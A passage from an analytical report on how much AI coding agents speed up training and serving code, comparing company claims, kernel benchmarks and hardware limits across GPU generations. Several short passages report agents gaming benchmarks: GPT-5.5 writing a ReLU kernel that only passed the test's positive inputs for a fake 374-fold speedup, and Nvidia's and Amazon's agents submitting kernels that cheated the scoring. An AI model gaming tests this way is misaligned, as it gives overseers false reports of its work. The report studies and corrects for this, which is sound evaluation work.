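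These savings reduce the cost of running Google's services but don't directly raise the utilization of a training cluster. The follow-up has no new figure for Gemini's training time. Google may have found further savings and kept them private, but the public evidence is still a single 1% cut in training time, equivalent to about three days of growth if effective compute triples every year.

The follow-up also reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and improved the model's quality. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes Klarna's engineers, who say that AlphaEvolve explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, or about 12 an hour, and credit it with "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried."

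A gain this large suggests that the original code left a lot of room for improvement. By Amdahl's law, a doubling is possible only if the changes affected code that took at least half of the training time. Google's kernel took about 5%. Google has specialists who tune Gemini's kernels, while a payments company like Klarna is more likely to have large inefficiencies, such as the debugging option left on in one of Nvidia's own jobs. Neither Google post gives the utilization of Klarna's hardware before or after the change, so we can't tell how close the new code is to the hardware limit.

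Some of Klarna's gain may not come from systems engineering. The architectural rewrites and better model quality suggest that AlphaEvolve changed the model as well as the code that runs it, so part of the gain would count as algorithmic efficiency. InfoQ (2026) reports that Klarna kept the bit-exact reproducibility that its work requires. This presumably means that two runs of the new code give identical results, since an improved model can't match the old one bit for bit.

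AlphaEvolve has done much less well against mature code. Slides from a talk hosted by the compiler project LLVM (2025) describe its attempts to write rules for inlining, which replaces a function call with the function's own code. Programs performed 33% worse with its first rule than with the hand-written one, and still 0.2% worse with its final rule. On another compiler problem, it narrowed a deficit from 0.55% to 0.15%. A preliminary result for XLA, Google's machine-learning compiler, was 7% better than the manual rules, although this search relied on a cost model.

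### Meta's KernelEvolve

Meta's problem, unlike Google's, is that it has more kernels than its experts can tune. Its advertising systems use over 1,500 ranking models, which run on Nvidia and AMD chips and on Meta's own MTIA accelerators. These models include many unusual operations that chip makers' libraries have no kernels for.

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes the agent that Meta built to write these kernels. The agent runs a loop like AlphaEvolve's. A kernel's score is the running time of a reference version divided by the kernel's own running time, or zero if the kernel fails. Profiling tools also identify why a kernel is slow, for example because it is waiting for memory, and the next prompt includes that diagnosis. Public language models have no information about MTIA's instructions, so Meta gives the agent the chip's manuals to consult.

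Individual kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times faster than their versions in PyTorch, a standard machine learning framework. The 17-fold gain came on part of a normalization operation on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip. Gains for whole models were much smaller. Meta (2026) reports that throughput rose by over 60% when serving Andromeda, an ads model, on Nvidia GPUs, and by over 25% when training another ads model on MTIA.

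Meta compared KernelEvolve with a version of Andromeda that already used PyTorch's compiler and the chip makers' libraries, rather than with naive code. Meta gives less detail about the baseline for the training result. MTIA, Meta's own chip, has had far less outside engineering than Nvidia's chips, so its earlier kernels may have been easier to beat.

A 25% rise in throughput cuts the time needed for the same training by 20%, which is 20 times Google's saving. A large language model is unlikely to gain as much, because it spends most of its time on matrix multiplication, for which experts have already written fast kernels. Meta's ads models, by contrast, use over 200 different operations just to prepare their data.

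A new kernel can also eliminate network delays. If MTIA lacks a kernel for even one of these preparatory operations, Meta may have to run that operation on separate servers. In one production model, the extra network traffic added 10–20 milliseconds to each request, which had a time limit of less than 100 milliseconds.

### OpenAI's serving costs

When serving its models, OpenAI used to split the requests on each accelerator into a fixed number of chunks, which works badly when some requests are much longer than others. Its coding agent Codex analyzed weeks of traffic and wrote new rules for dividing the work. These rules raised token generation speed by over 20%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The old rule was simple, so this gain doesn't show that Codex can beat a carefully tuned scheduler.

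Three months later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) described how a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on the software that serves it. Sol rewrote production kernels without human direction and found calculations that the server could skip, do in advance or run in parallel. Together with other kernel improvements, these changes reduced end-to-end serving costs by 20%.

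Sol also improved its own draft model, a small model that predicts the next few tokens so that the main model can check them all at once. The chip can then produce several tokens, instead of one, each time it loads the main model's weights. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's design, and the resulting changes raised token-generation efficiency by over 15%.

OpenAI measured its three gains, in speed, cost and efficiency, separately and on two generations of models, and some of them may overlap. Their product, about 1.7, may therefore overstate the combined gain.

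Neither post gives a figure for faster training. Savings in serving raise effective compute only if OpenAI uses the freed chips for training. The same savings could also speed up reinforcement learning, because a model generates a lot of text during that training.

The next table converts the reported gains into the share of time or cost that they save.

| Company and task | Starting point | Reported gain | Saving on the whole task |
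|---|---|---|---|
| Google, training Gemini | Experts' tiling rule | Kernel 23% faster | 1% of time |
| Google, scheduling jobs | Rule in production | 0.7% of resources recovered | About 0.7% of capacity |
| Klarna, training a transformer | Not described | Throughput doubled | 50% of time |
| Meta, training an ads model on MTIA | Not described in detail | Over 25% more throughput | Over 20% of time |
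| Meta, serving Andromeda on Nvidia GPUs | PyTorch's compiler and chip makers' libraries | Over 60% more throughput | Over 37% of time |
| OpenAI, dividing up requests | Fixed number of chunks | Over 20% faster generation | Over 16% of generation time |
| OpenAI, kernels for GPT-5.6 | Earlier production kernels | 20% lower serving cost | 20% of cost |
| OpenAI, draft model for GPT-5.6 | Earlier draft model | Over 15% more efficient generation | Over 13% of generation cost |

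The smallest training saving in the table is also the only one for a leading language model. This may be because agents find smaller savings where experts have already done more optimization, but the table isn't enough to show this, since Google's figure covers only one kernel.

### Computing time and engineers' time

Most of these companies also report that their agents save labor. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve cut the work on Gemini's kernel from several months of engineering ("weeks" in Google DeepMind's announcement, published the same week) to days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve produced the cache rules in two days, while earlier ones took months of human effort. At Meta, KernelEvolve takes hours to write and tune a kernel for one type of chip, a job that takes an expert two to eight weeks.

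These savings are in engineers' time, which isn't part of the formula for effective compute. In a post about a related agent that runs experiments on ads models, Meta (2026) reports a five-fold increase in engineering output. That figure measures how much work engineers get done, so it can't be compared directly with a 25% gain in throughput.

Saving labor can still save compute, for example by delivering kernels earlier. Suppose a kernel raises a chip's throughput by 25% and Meta uses the chip for 18 months. Having the kernel from the first day rather than after six weeks raises total output over that period by about 1.6%.

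The larger effect probably comes from kernels that nobody would otherwise have tuned. Meta has over 8,000 kernels written in Triton, a language for programming accelerators. Tuning one kernel for one type of chip takes an engineer two to eight weeks, so tuning all of them would take one engineer roughly 300 to 1,200 years. Experts concentrate on the kernels that matter most, and an agent can work through the rest. Each of the remaining kernels may use little computing time, but together they could account for a meaningful share of it.

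People still have to write the evaluators, decide what to optimize and approve the results. If the "weeks" include this work and the "hours" leave it out, comparing them overstates the labor saved.

### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside these companies can reproduce the production figures, because that would require their models, workloads and clusters. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) found Google's infrastructure results impressive but wrote that the company had given too little information to evaluate them in depth. He also asked how much human time and computing went into AlphaEvolve's results, and how many attempts were made, including unsuccessful ones.

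Some of the evidence can be checked. Google published its scheduling rule in full, so other operators can try it on their own workloads, although they would not necessarily recover 0.7%. The kernel calculation above is also a weak check on the two published figures. They imply a share of about 5% for one kernel, which is plausible, whereas 90% would have been suspicious.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system, built by other researchers using the same general method, that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The benchmarks were algorithm design problems, so the results support the search method but not the savings in Google's data centers. Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve. Customers run the evaluator on their own machines and can measure the gain directly.

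The public evidence for KernelEvolve comes from KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing problems. Meta reports that for every problem, its agent wrote a correct kernel that ran faster than the PyTorch reference. Outsiders can run the same problems with their own agents, but beating the reference is much easier than beating an expert. OpenAI has released FpSan, a tool it uses to check that kernels written by Sol are correct. Other developers can use FpSan, but they can't inspect the production kernels or the bills behind the 20% saving.

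The companies also choose which results to publish, and good results help the products or reputations of Google, Meta and OpenAI. Klarna's statement appears in a post that advertises AlphaEvolve to new customers. Without the data on failed attempts that Davis asked for, we can't estimate what an agent would save on a typical piece of production code.

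## How much can agents improve code that experts have already tuned?

In controlled tests, the best agents typically make officially recommended training and serving setups run about 1.3 times as fast. Their gains over untuned code are several times larger, but their best gain over the leading attention kernels is about 10%. The starting code explains much of this spread, so a speedup is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline.

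### Official recipes

Wu and colleagues designed RSIBench-Infra to test agents on whole jobs rather than single kernels. It has 16 serving tasks and 4 training tasks, which use 1 to 32 accelerators. Each task starts from the setup that the makers of the serving or training software recommend. The agent has eight hours and can change anything from launch settings to individual chip instructions. Wu and colleagues then install its changes on clean machines and time the whole job.

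A speedup counts only if quality holds up. For example, most of the language models must still score well enough on questions about long texts. For the training tasks, the new code must process a fixed set of data and closely match the original run. In three of the four training tasks, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) must stay within 2% of the original at every update, and the size of the gradient within 15%. These checks cover at most 64 updates, so they could miss a small numerical fault that damages a model only after weeks of training.

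Seven models produced 130 scored results, and 86 of these (66.2%) were more than 1.10 times as fast as the recipe. Claude Opus 5.5 has only ten results because its provider's safety filter stopped it on the other tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Share above 1.10 times | Median speedup | Average time used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 80% | 1.34 | 3 h 25 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 80% | 1.33 | 3 h 36 min |
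| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20 | 60% | 1.28 | 6 h 29 min |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 70% | 1.28 | 5 h 26 min |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 20 | 70% | 1.21 | 6 h 53 min |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 60% | 1.13 | 5 h 9 min |
| Seed Evolving | 20 | 50% | 1.09 | 5 h 42 min |

Each model tried each task only once, so the ranking could easily change in a second round. Wu and colleagues also found no confirmed new optimization in 7 of the 86 faster submissions, which suggests that some of the measured speedups were noise. Without those seven, the share falls from 66% to 61%.

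Many of the successful changes used features that the software already had. Agents changed how the software compiles or replays its operations in 35 submissions, and 31 of those beat the 1.10 threshold. They turned on or adjusted speculative decoding, the technique behind OpenAI's draft model, in 23 submissions, and 22 of those beat the threshold. One agent switched on a feature that the recipe had left disabled. A recipe has to work for many users, so it can't be tuned for one workload. A lab that has already tuned its own setup would probably gain less than these medians.

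Agents had less success with communication between chips. Only 4 of the 9 submissions that changed it beat the threshold. The sample is small, but the result matters because communication is one of the main reasons large sparse models train at low utilization.

### How much room the recipes left

The four training recipes were already fairly close to the hardware limits that Wu and colleagues calculated.

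| Training task | Share of the calculated limit | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on math problems, 30-billion-parameter sparse model | 36% | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on geometry problems with images, 8-billion-parameter model | 61% | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples, 7-billion-parameter model | 66% | 1.5 |
| Training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one | 68% | 1.5 |

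These limits come from a simulator, and if it leaves out delays that no software can remove, the real room for improvement is smaller. But an agent could beat a modeled limit by finding a way for the code to do less work.

The tasks probably leave less room for improvement than the pretraining of a leading model does. They use only 8 or 16 GPUs, so little time goes into communication. They also run on Nvidia's H20, which has slow arithmetic relative to its memory bandwidth, so its arithmetic units are easier to keep busy. By comparison, the simple bound from utilization is 4.8 for Beam's pretraining on 6,144 newer GPUs.

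The limits also show how far a given speedup takes a job:

speedup = share of the limit after the change / share of the limit before it

Claude Opus 5.5 made a text-diffusion model (one that generates text by repeatedly refining a draft) 6.1 times as fast, which took it from 14% of the limit to about 88%. Qwen3.8-Max made the large language model Inkling 3.3 times as fast, which took it from 18% of the limit to 59%. The four training recipes all started too close to the limit for gains this large.

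### Kernels measured against the hardware limit

SOL-ExecBench is Nvidia's public benchmark for kernels written by AI agents ("SOL" stands for speed of light). Its 235 problems come from 124 AI models. For each problem, Nvidia publishes the running time of a PyTorch baseline and the shortest time that its B200 GPU would need. The score is

score = (T_base − T_limit) / ((T − T_limit) + (T_base − T_limit))

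where T is the new kernel's time. A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. A score of two thirds means that the agent has removed half of the avoidable time. RSIBench-Infra uses the same formula for whole jobs, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.667 there.

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that ran over a thousand agents at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5. It took first place on the three SOL-ExecBench leaderboards it entered. Its kernels ran on average 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's baseline across 209 problems.

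Nvidia calculates that a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as that baseline on the single and fused operations, and about 38 times as fast on the problems with low-precision number formats. The baseline therefore ran at about 10% of the maximum speed in the first group and 3% in the second. CompoundingKernel's average speedups over the baseline were 4.0 times on single operations, 3.6 on fused ones and 9.2 on the low-precision problems, which puts its kernels at very roughly 40%, 36% and 24% of the maximum.

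The same kernels look much better against a weaker baseline. On Amazon's machines, they ran 11.2 times as fast as code from torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic compiler, compared with 4.47 times as fast as Nvidia's baseline in the official comparison. Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed, which accounts for a factor of 1.19. The compiler's code also took 2.11 times as long to run as Nvidia's baseline, and 4.47 × 1.19 × 2.11 ≈ 11.2. Relying on the larger number alone would overstate the agents' contribution by a factor of 2.5.

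CompoundingKernel's kernels were furthest from the limit on plain matrix multiplication and on full model layers. This matters for training because matrix multiplications take most of the time. On 21 of the 209 problems, the agents achieved a speedup of less than 1.5 times, and on two of those their kernel was slower than the baseline.

### Kernels measured against production code

Alibaba's Atrex-Bench compares agents' kernels with those that companies use in production. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, took 30 operations from clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. The benchmark weights operations by GPU time, and five of them account for about 64% of the weight, so success on a rare operation barely changes an agent's total score.

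GPT-5.5 had the best total, at 10.7% of the hardware limit. On the median operation, its kernels were 3.06 times as fast as torch.compile's code but only 0.85 times as fast as the production kernel. Claude Opus 4.7's kernels ran at 0.99 times the speed of the production kernels, but its total was 5.9% of the limit because it did badly on the operations that use the most GPU time.

We can also estimate how close the production kernels came to the limit. GPT-5.5 reached 12.9% of the limit on the median operation, and dividing that by 0.85 gives about 15% for the production kernels. The estimate is rough, since medians don't divide exactly, but it suggests that the experts had left a lot of room for improvement too.

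Some of that apparent room for improvement doesn't exist. One of the smaller operations moves only about 29 kilobytes, which would take an H100 about 9 nanoseconds at full memory bandwidth, but starting any kernel takes far longer than that. Engineers can get closer to the limit on operations this small only by merging them with others.

The test was also hard because the agents had to write in FlyDSL, a programming language that barely appears in their training data, for a chip that Nvidia didn't make. Alibaba also built a specialized agent that profiles its kernels, revises them and consults a library of optimization techniques. In a case study, that agent beat the hand-tuned production kernels on both attention operations. The 10.7% therefore reflects how general-purpose coding agents perform in an unfamiliar setting, and a specialized agent can do better.

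*AVO* (2026), a paper from Nvidia whose title is short for agentic variation operators, tested an agent on attention kernels, which are among the most carefully tuned kernels. The agent generates new candidate programs from existing ones as part of an evolutionary search. After seven days, its kernels were up to 10.5% faster than leading versions in the most favorable configuration, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

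### Do the agents know what the experts know?

An agent can write slow code because it doesn't know the best design or because it can't implement that design well. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *D2K-BENCH* by giving agents 26 kernel problems for the B200, with and without an explanation of an expert's design. The explanation covered the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques, but not code or tuning settings.

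One problem comes from Muon, an optimizer that updates a model's parameters during training. The direct method takes five steps, each with two multiplications involving a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, for a total of ten. The expert's version does most of its computation on smaller 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and uses the large matrix in only four multiplications. It gives the same answer apart from rounding. Tuning a kernel that keeps the original ten multiplications would not produce this saving.

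GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem correctly with and without the experts' explanations. Their average speedup was 1.69 without the explanations and 2.49 with them, so the code they wrote without help took about 47% longer to run. That comparison doesn't depend on the baseline, because both runs used the same one. The agents could implement much of what the experts knew, but without the explanations they hadn't thought of it themselves.

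### Why all these figures can be true

The results look contradictory only if we read them as measurements of the same thing.

| Source | What the agents' code is compared with | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Code from torch.compile | 11.2 |
| Qu and colleagues | Nvidia's PyTorch baseline | 4.40 |
| Yang and colleagues | Code from torch.compile | 3.06 |
| Wu and colleagues | Official recipes, timed as whole jobs | 1.33 |
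| Nvidia's *AVO* | Leading attention kernels | Up to 1.105 |
| Yang and colleagues | Kernels in production | 0.85 |

Suppose an agent writes a kernel that reaches 40% of the hardware limit. The kernel is four times as fast as code at 10% of the limit, a third faster than code at 30%, and slower than code at 50%. The speedup therefore depends on the starting code as well as the agent's skill. The tests also used different models, chips and kinds of agents, so the starting code doesn't explain every difference in the table.

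Whole jobs gain less than kernels because of Amdahl's law. Suppose that matrix multiplications take 70% of a job's time and agents make them 5% faster, while everything else becomes 4.4 times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.70/1.05 + 0.30/4.4) ≈ 1.36

This is close to the median for the best agents on RSIBench-Infra, although I chose the numbers for illustration. The example is generous, since it assumes the rest of the job is no better than Nvidia's PyTorch baseline. Qu and colleagues expect smaller gains when they put their kernels into real serving software, because it already uses tuned kernels.

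### Weak baselines and faulty tests

KernelBench, the benchmark on which Meta tested KernelEvolve, can overstate how much a model speeds up code. When *KernelBench* (2025) introduced the benchmark, language models beat ordinary PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the problems on average. By 2026, GPT-5.5 had an average speedup of 1.43 under the standard test. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made the test stricter, and the average fell to 0.88, which means the model's kernels were on average slower than the code they were supposed to improve.

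The largest correction was to turn on TF32 for the baseline. TF32 is a mode on recent Nvidia GPUs that runs 32-bit matrix multiplications on the chip's fast matrix units with slightly less precision. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but it was off in the standard test's baseline, so a model could get a large speedup just by calling Nvidia's own library with TF32 on. On the problems that combine several operations, the correction cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88.

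Zhang and colleagues also found models exploiting the test data. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The standard test used only positive inputs, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the numbers unchanged when the input matched the test's size. The kernel passed with a reported 374-fold speedup. The stricter version also tests each kernel on larger, smaller and negative inputs.

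The 0.88 is a poor estimate of what agents can do, because GPT-5.5 made five separate attempts at each problem and could not run its code, see the errors and revise it. It also did much better in the 16-bit format BF16, where PyTorch uses the fast matrix units by default, averaging 1.63 on the problems that combine several operations. But the PyTorch baseline ran those operations one at a time, and torch.compile would have fused many of them automatically, so 1.63 overstates the gain over a well-chosen baseline.

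Weak baselines can distort results for whole models too. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten language models ran on average 3.91 times as fast on A100 GPUs and 6.98 times as fast on H100s as they did in PyTorch's basic mode, which runs each operation separately. The four standard transformer models averaged speedups of only about 2.2 on the A100 and 2.5 on the H100, while the four Mamba models, which use a different architecture, averaged 11 and 17.

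The baseline didn't use the fast kernels that experts had already written for Mamba. Zeng and colleagues also compared their code with expert kernels for attention and for Mamba's main operation, and it was faster in some settings and slower in others. Most of the 11-fold and 17-fold gains therefore probably came from replacing code that no careful operator would have used.

A kernel that is faster on its own can even make the full model slower. Zeng and colleagues' agent rewrote one layer of an image model, and the new version was clearly faster when timed by itself but slowed down the full model. In the separate test, the layer had to load its inputs from main memory, and the agent had optimized that step. In the full model, the previous layer had just produced those inputs, so they were still in the chip's fast memory and the original code had no such delay to remove.

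The same caution applies to Anthropic's best-known figure. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company reports that a model made a piece of training code run 52 times as fast. If the hardware and the required computation stayed the same, the original code ran at no more than 1/52, or 1.9%, of the hardware limit. Beam's pretraining already runs too close to that limit for optimization to speed it up that much. In a more extreme case, CompoundingKernel's solution to one SOL-ExecBench problem was 1,062 times as fast as the baseline.

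Such a task is still useful for comparing models, because each can start from the same code. But a rise from 26 to 52 wouldn't mean that the newer model can save twice as much on a real training run.

### Do gains flatten during a search?

Most of CompoundingKernel's gains came early. Each group of problems saw 73–85% of its total score improvement in the first 15% of the run's duration, and the first 2% of kernels the agents tested produced 81% of the gain.

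The score exaggerates this flattening because it rises more slowly as a kernel nears the limit. Converting scores into speeds roughly corrects for this. For single operations, the average score was 0.747 at the first measurement, about 1% of the way through the run, and 0.893 at the end. If a perfect kernel is 10 times as fast as the baseline, these scores correspond to speedups of about 2.5x and 4.8x. The speedup was already between 3.9x and 4.3x after 15% of the run, so the remaining 85% made the kernels only about 12–22% faster.

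Late in the search, agents often had to accept a slower kernel before they could find a faster one. On one low-precision problem, the agents had a kernel 9.7 times as fast as the baseline when one agent rewrote the kernel's attention code for the B200's newest matrix instructions. The first version of the rewrite was only 1.5 times as fast as the baseline. Two attempts later, the new design reached 14 times, and kernels derived from it eventually reached 27 times. About a third of the final kernels descended from one that ran at less than 90% of the speed of the best kernel at the time. A search that accepts only improvements would have missed these final kernels, and could have stopped improving earlier for that reason alone.

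RSIBench-Infra is weaker evidence of where gains stop, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ended their runs on their own with more than half of their eight hours unused. They might have improved the code further if they had continued.

### Do stronger models reach higher?

Stronger models can probably improve code more than weaker ones, but no one has tested this by having different models use the same search until each stops improving. On RSIBench-Infra, stronger models were faster and more reliable, but their median gains were not much larger: 1.33 for GPT-6 Astra and 1.28 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models differed far more on Atrex-Bench, where GPT-5.5 got nine times as close to the hardware limit as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

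Results on SOL-ExecBench have also improved quickly. In April 2026, the software company Cursor and Nvidia reported that a group of agents had sped up kernels for the same 235 problems by 38%. By November, CompoundingKernel's average speedup was 4.40x on 209 of them. If the baselines are comparable, that's a large advance in seven months. But the number of agents, the time they had and the search method may all have changed along with the model, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the model.

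In Li and colleagues' test, expert explanations told the agents which design to use for each problem. A better model might raise the limit on improvement by thinking of those designs itself, gaining up to the missing factor of 1.47 on those problems. Reading general documents about optimization techniques doesn't seem to be enough. Qu and colleagues required half of their agents to consult such documents, and those agents' best kernels were no faster than the others' (the ratio was 0.98).

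### Does measurement hold the search back?

Agents can write kernels faster than they can be tested. Early in CompoundingKernel's run, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time. Each agent reserved a GPU while its code was still compiling on a CPU. After Qu and colleagues moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other changes at the same time, 3.6 times as many kernels were tested per hour on the same GPUs.

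A comparison of two ways of running the search showed a similar pattern. In one, a language model chose which kernel to work on next, and in the other, a fixed formula did. Given the same amount of time, the language model did better on 35 of 38 problems, mainly because its search produced 2.4 times as many correct kernels. When both methods had tested the same number, it led on only 15 of the 38.

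Qu and colleagues conclude that reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limit how far a search can grow, but they haven't tested this directly by varying the number of agents. Their curves suggest that faster testing would mostly make the search finish sooner. If the first 2% of attempts deliver 81% of the gain, doubling the attempts per hour can't make the final code much faster.

Testing also has to catch cheating and fragile code, which takes more GPU time. Nvidia's team rejected 14.5% of its own agents' submissions on SOL-ExecBench because they scored well without doing the real work. Amazon's agents cheated too, and some of their fast kernels failed on input sizes outside the official test. On one problem, fixing the kernel cut the speedup from 5.7x to 4.2x. The agents then built on the corrected kernel and reached 15.2x, so the stricter test didn't hold back the final result.

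Measurement will be a much bigger obstacle for large training runs. Timing a kernel takes one GPU for a short while, but testing a new communication scheme at full scale takes the whole cluster. A ten-minute trial on Beam's 6,144 GPUs would use 1,024 GPU-hours. A hundred such trials would use about 3% as much GPU time as Beam's pretraining, so the search would have to save more than that to yield a net saving within one run. Engineers can run most trials on fewer chips, but some delays appear only at full scale.

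## Does each new accelerator generation restore the room for improvement?

New chips restore room for improvement in code written for older ones. FlashAttention-2, the second version of a widely used attention kernel, ran at up to 73% of peak speed on Nvidia's A100 but only about 35% on the next generation, the H100. Better code could therefore run at most 1.4 times faster on the A100 and 2.9 times faster on the H100. Engineers then rewrote the kernel for the H100 and raised its speed to 75% of peak.

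The reset is smaller for a whole training job, because chip makers' own libraries already run most of the matrix multiplication well.

### Why old code falls behind

With each new chip, some parts get faster by much more than others. An H100 has 132 identical processors, and a B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, has 148. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) lists what one of these processors can do in a clock cycle.

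| Per processor and clock cycle | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix operations (16-bit) | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Exponentials | 16 | 16 |
| Bytes read from shared memory | 128 | 128 |

Attention needs all three. It multiplies matrices to score how relevant each token is to the others, uses exponentials to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1 (a step called softmax), and multiplies matrices again to combine the tokens. For a block of M by N scores, with attention heads of size d, the B200 needs

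matrix cycles = 4MNd / 8,192

exponential cycles = MN / 16

If M, N and d are all 128, each part takes 1,024 cycles. On the H100, the matrix part takes 2,048 cycles and the exponentials still take 1,024.

Suppose a simple kernel does its matrix multiplications and its other work one after the other. It needs 3,072 cycles on the H100 and keeps the matrix units busy for 67% of that time. On the B200 it needs 2,048 cycles and keeps them busy for 50%. The B200's matrix units are twice as fast, but the kernel runs only 1.5 times as fast. Overlapping the two parts perfectly would speed the kernel up by a factor of 1.5 on the H100 and 2 on the B200, so the same code has more room for improvement on the newer chip.

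Smaller heads make the imbalance worse. With a head dimension of 64, the B200 takes 512 cycles for the matrix multiplications and 1,024 for the exponentials, so even perfect overlap leaves the matrix units idle half the time.

Main memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than computing speed. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) lists the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second and its memory bandwidth as up to 2.0 terabytes per second. The H100 has 3.2 times that peak speed but only 1.7 times the bandwidth. To reach peak speed, a kernel must do about 156 operations per byte moved to or from memory on the A100, and 295 on the H100. A kernel that does 200 could reach peak speed on the A100, but memory bandwidth limits it to 68% of peak on the H100.

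New chips also have instructions and kinds of memory that old code doesn't use. The H100 can multiply matrices while the same processor does other work, and it has a dedicated unit for moving data. The B200 adds 256 kilobytes of memory per processor just for the results of matrix multiplication. The B200 also can't execute the H100's matrix instructions, so FlashAttention-3, which was written for the H100, doesn't run on it.

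Even two chips of the same generation may need different kernels. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels written for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell GPUs can't fully exploit the data-center Blackwell GPUs, which have extra memory that the consumer GPUs lack. Using the faster FP8 and FP4 formats in attention requires a further redesign, which *FLAMIA* (2026) describes.

### FlashAttention on three generations

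The first FlashAttention, from 2022, split attention into blocks that fit in fast on-chip memory, so the chip no longer had to write the full table of scores to main memory. It reached 25–40% of the A100's peak speed. In the best published 16-bit results for later versions, the share of peak falls on a new chip and recovers after a rewrite.

| Chip | Code | Operations per second (trillions) | Share of peak | Largest possible speedup |
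|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FlashAttention-2 | 230 | 73% | 1.4 |
| H100 | FlashAttention-2 | 335 | About 35% | 2.9 |
| H100 | FlashAttention-3 | 740 | 75% | 1.3 |
| B200 | FlashAttention-3 | Does not run | – | – |
| B200 | FlashAttention-4 | 1,613 | 71% | 1.4 |

The changes Dao made for FlashAttention-2 were mostly not specific to the A100. He cut the arithmetic outside matrix multiplication, where each operation takes an A100 about 16 times as long as one inside it. He also divided long texts among the chip's 108 processors, some of which had been idle when the batch was small. Within each processor, he gave every group of threads its own rows of the score table, so the groups no longer had to combine partial results through shared memory.

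The next rewrite, *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024), used the H100's new features. It assigned some threads only to fetch data and others only to compute. It also made two groups of threads take turns, so that one group's softmax ran during the other's matrix multiplications. In one test, taking turns raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 trillion operations per second. Overall, the forward pass was 1.5–2.0 times as fast as with FlashAttention-2, and the backward pass 1.5–1.75 times as fast.

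On the B200, exponentials take as long as matrix multiplication, so Zadouri and colleagues designed FlashAttention-4 to compute fewer of them on the slow unit. It calculates 10–25% of them with a polynomial approximation on other arithmetic units that would otherwise be mostly idle. It also does less rescaling. Attention kernels subtract the largest score so far to keep the numbers in range, and normally rescale earlier results when they reach a larger score. FlashAttention-4 rescales only when the correction would exceed a factor of 256, and corrects for the rest at the end.

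Shared memory limits the speed of the backward pass. Each block needs 3,328 cycles of shared-memory traffic and 2,560 cycles of matrix work, so even if the two overlapped perfectly, the pass would reach only 77% of peak matrix throughput. The B200 lets two groups of threads share a matrix multiplication, so each group loads only half of one of the matrices. This cuts the traffic to 2,688 cycles and raises the maximum to 95%.

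New chips create new problems as well as reopening old ones. On the H100, exponentials took only half as long as matrix multiplication, so a programmer who knew the best H100 code would still have had to find these techniques.

The tuned versions all reached nearly the same share of peak speed (73%, 75% and 71%). From the A100 to the B200, tuned attention became 7.0 times as fast, while peak speed rose 7.2-fold. The rewrites thus let the kernel speed up about as much as the hardware did, but no more.

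### What vendors' libraries already recover

Attention is an extreme case. Shah and colleagues note that optimized matrix multiplication reached 80–90% of peak on the H100 when FlashAttention-2 reached 35%. (Their 80–90% exceeds the 74% ceiling implied by the clock speed Nvidia measured in continuous running, perhaps because kernel benchmarks are short.) Dao gives the same 80–90% for the A100. Whatever room for improvement each new chip had opened up in matrix multiplication was therefore mostly gone by the time these papers came out.

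On the B200, FlashAttention-4's forward pass was 1.1–1.3 times as fast as the attention kernels in version 9.13 of Nvidia's cuDNN library, and 2.1–2.7 times as fast as a Triton implementation that used B200-specific instructions. Dividing FlashAttention-4's 71% of peak by these factors puts cuDNN at roughly 55–65% and Triton at 26–34%. The calculation is rough because each kernel may reach its best speed at a different input length. A developer who called Nvidia's library would have gained much less from switching to FlashAttention-4 than one who had written a kernel in Triton.

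The *FlashAttention-4* blog post reports that the developers worked with the cuDNN team to include some of FlashAttention-4's techniques in cuDNN from versions 9.13 and 9.14 on, and that the latest version of cuDNN is about as fast as FlashAttention-4. Version 9.13 may already have benefited from this work, so the version customers had at Blackwell's launch could have been slower than FlashAttention-4 by more than a factor of 1.3.

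We can estimate what a reset of attention costs a whole job. In language-model inference, the linear layers do about 70% of the arithmetic and attention about 25%, according to Nvidia's *Extract More Kernel Performance with NVIDIA CompileIQ Auto-Tuning*. Suppose that the linear layers run at 85% of peak thanks to the vendor's library, and that a rewrite raises attention from 35% to 75%. Leaving out the remaining 5%, the speedup is

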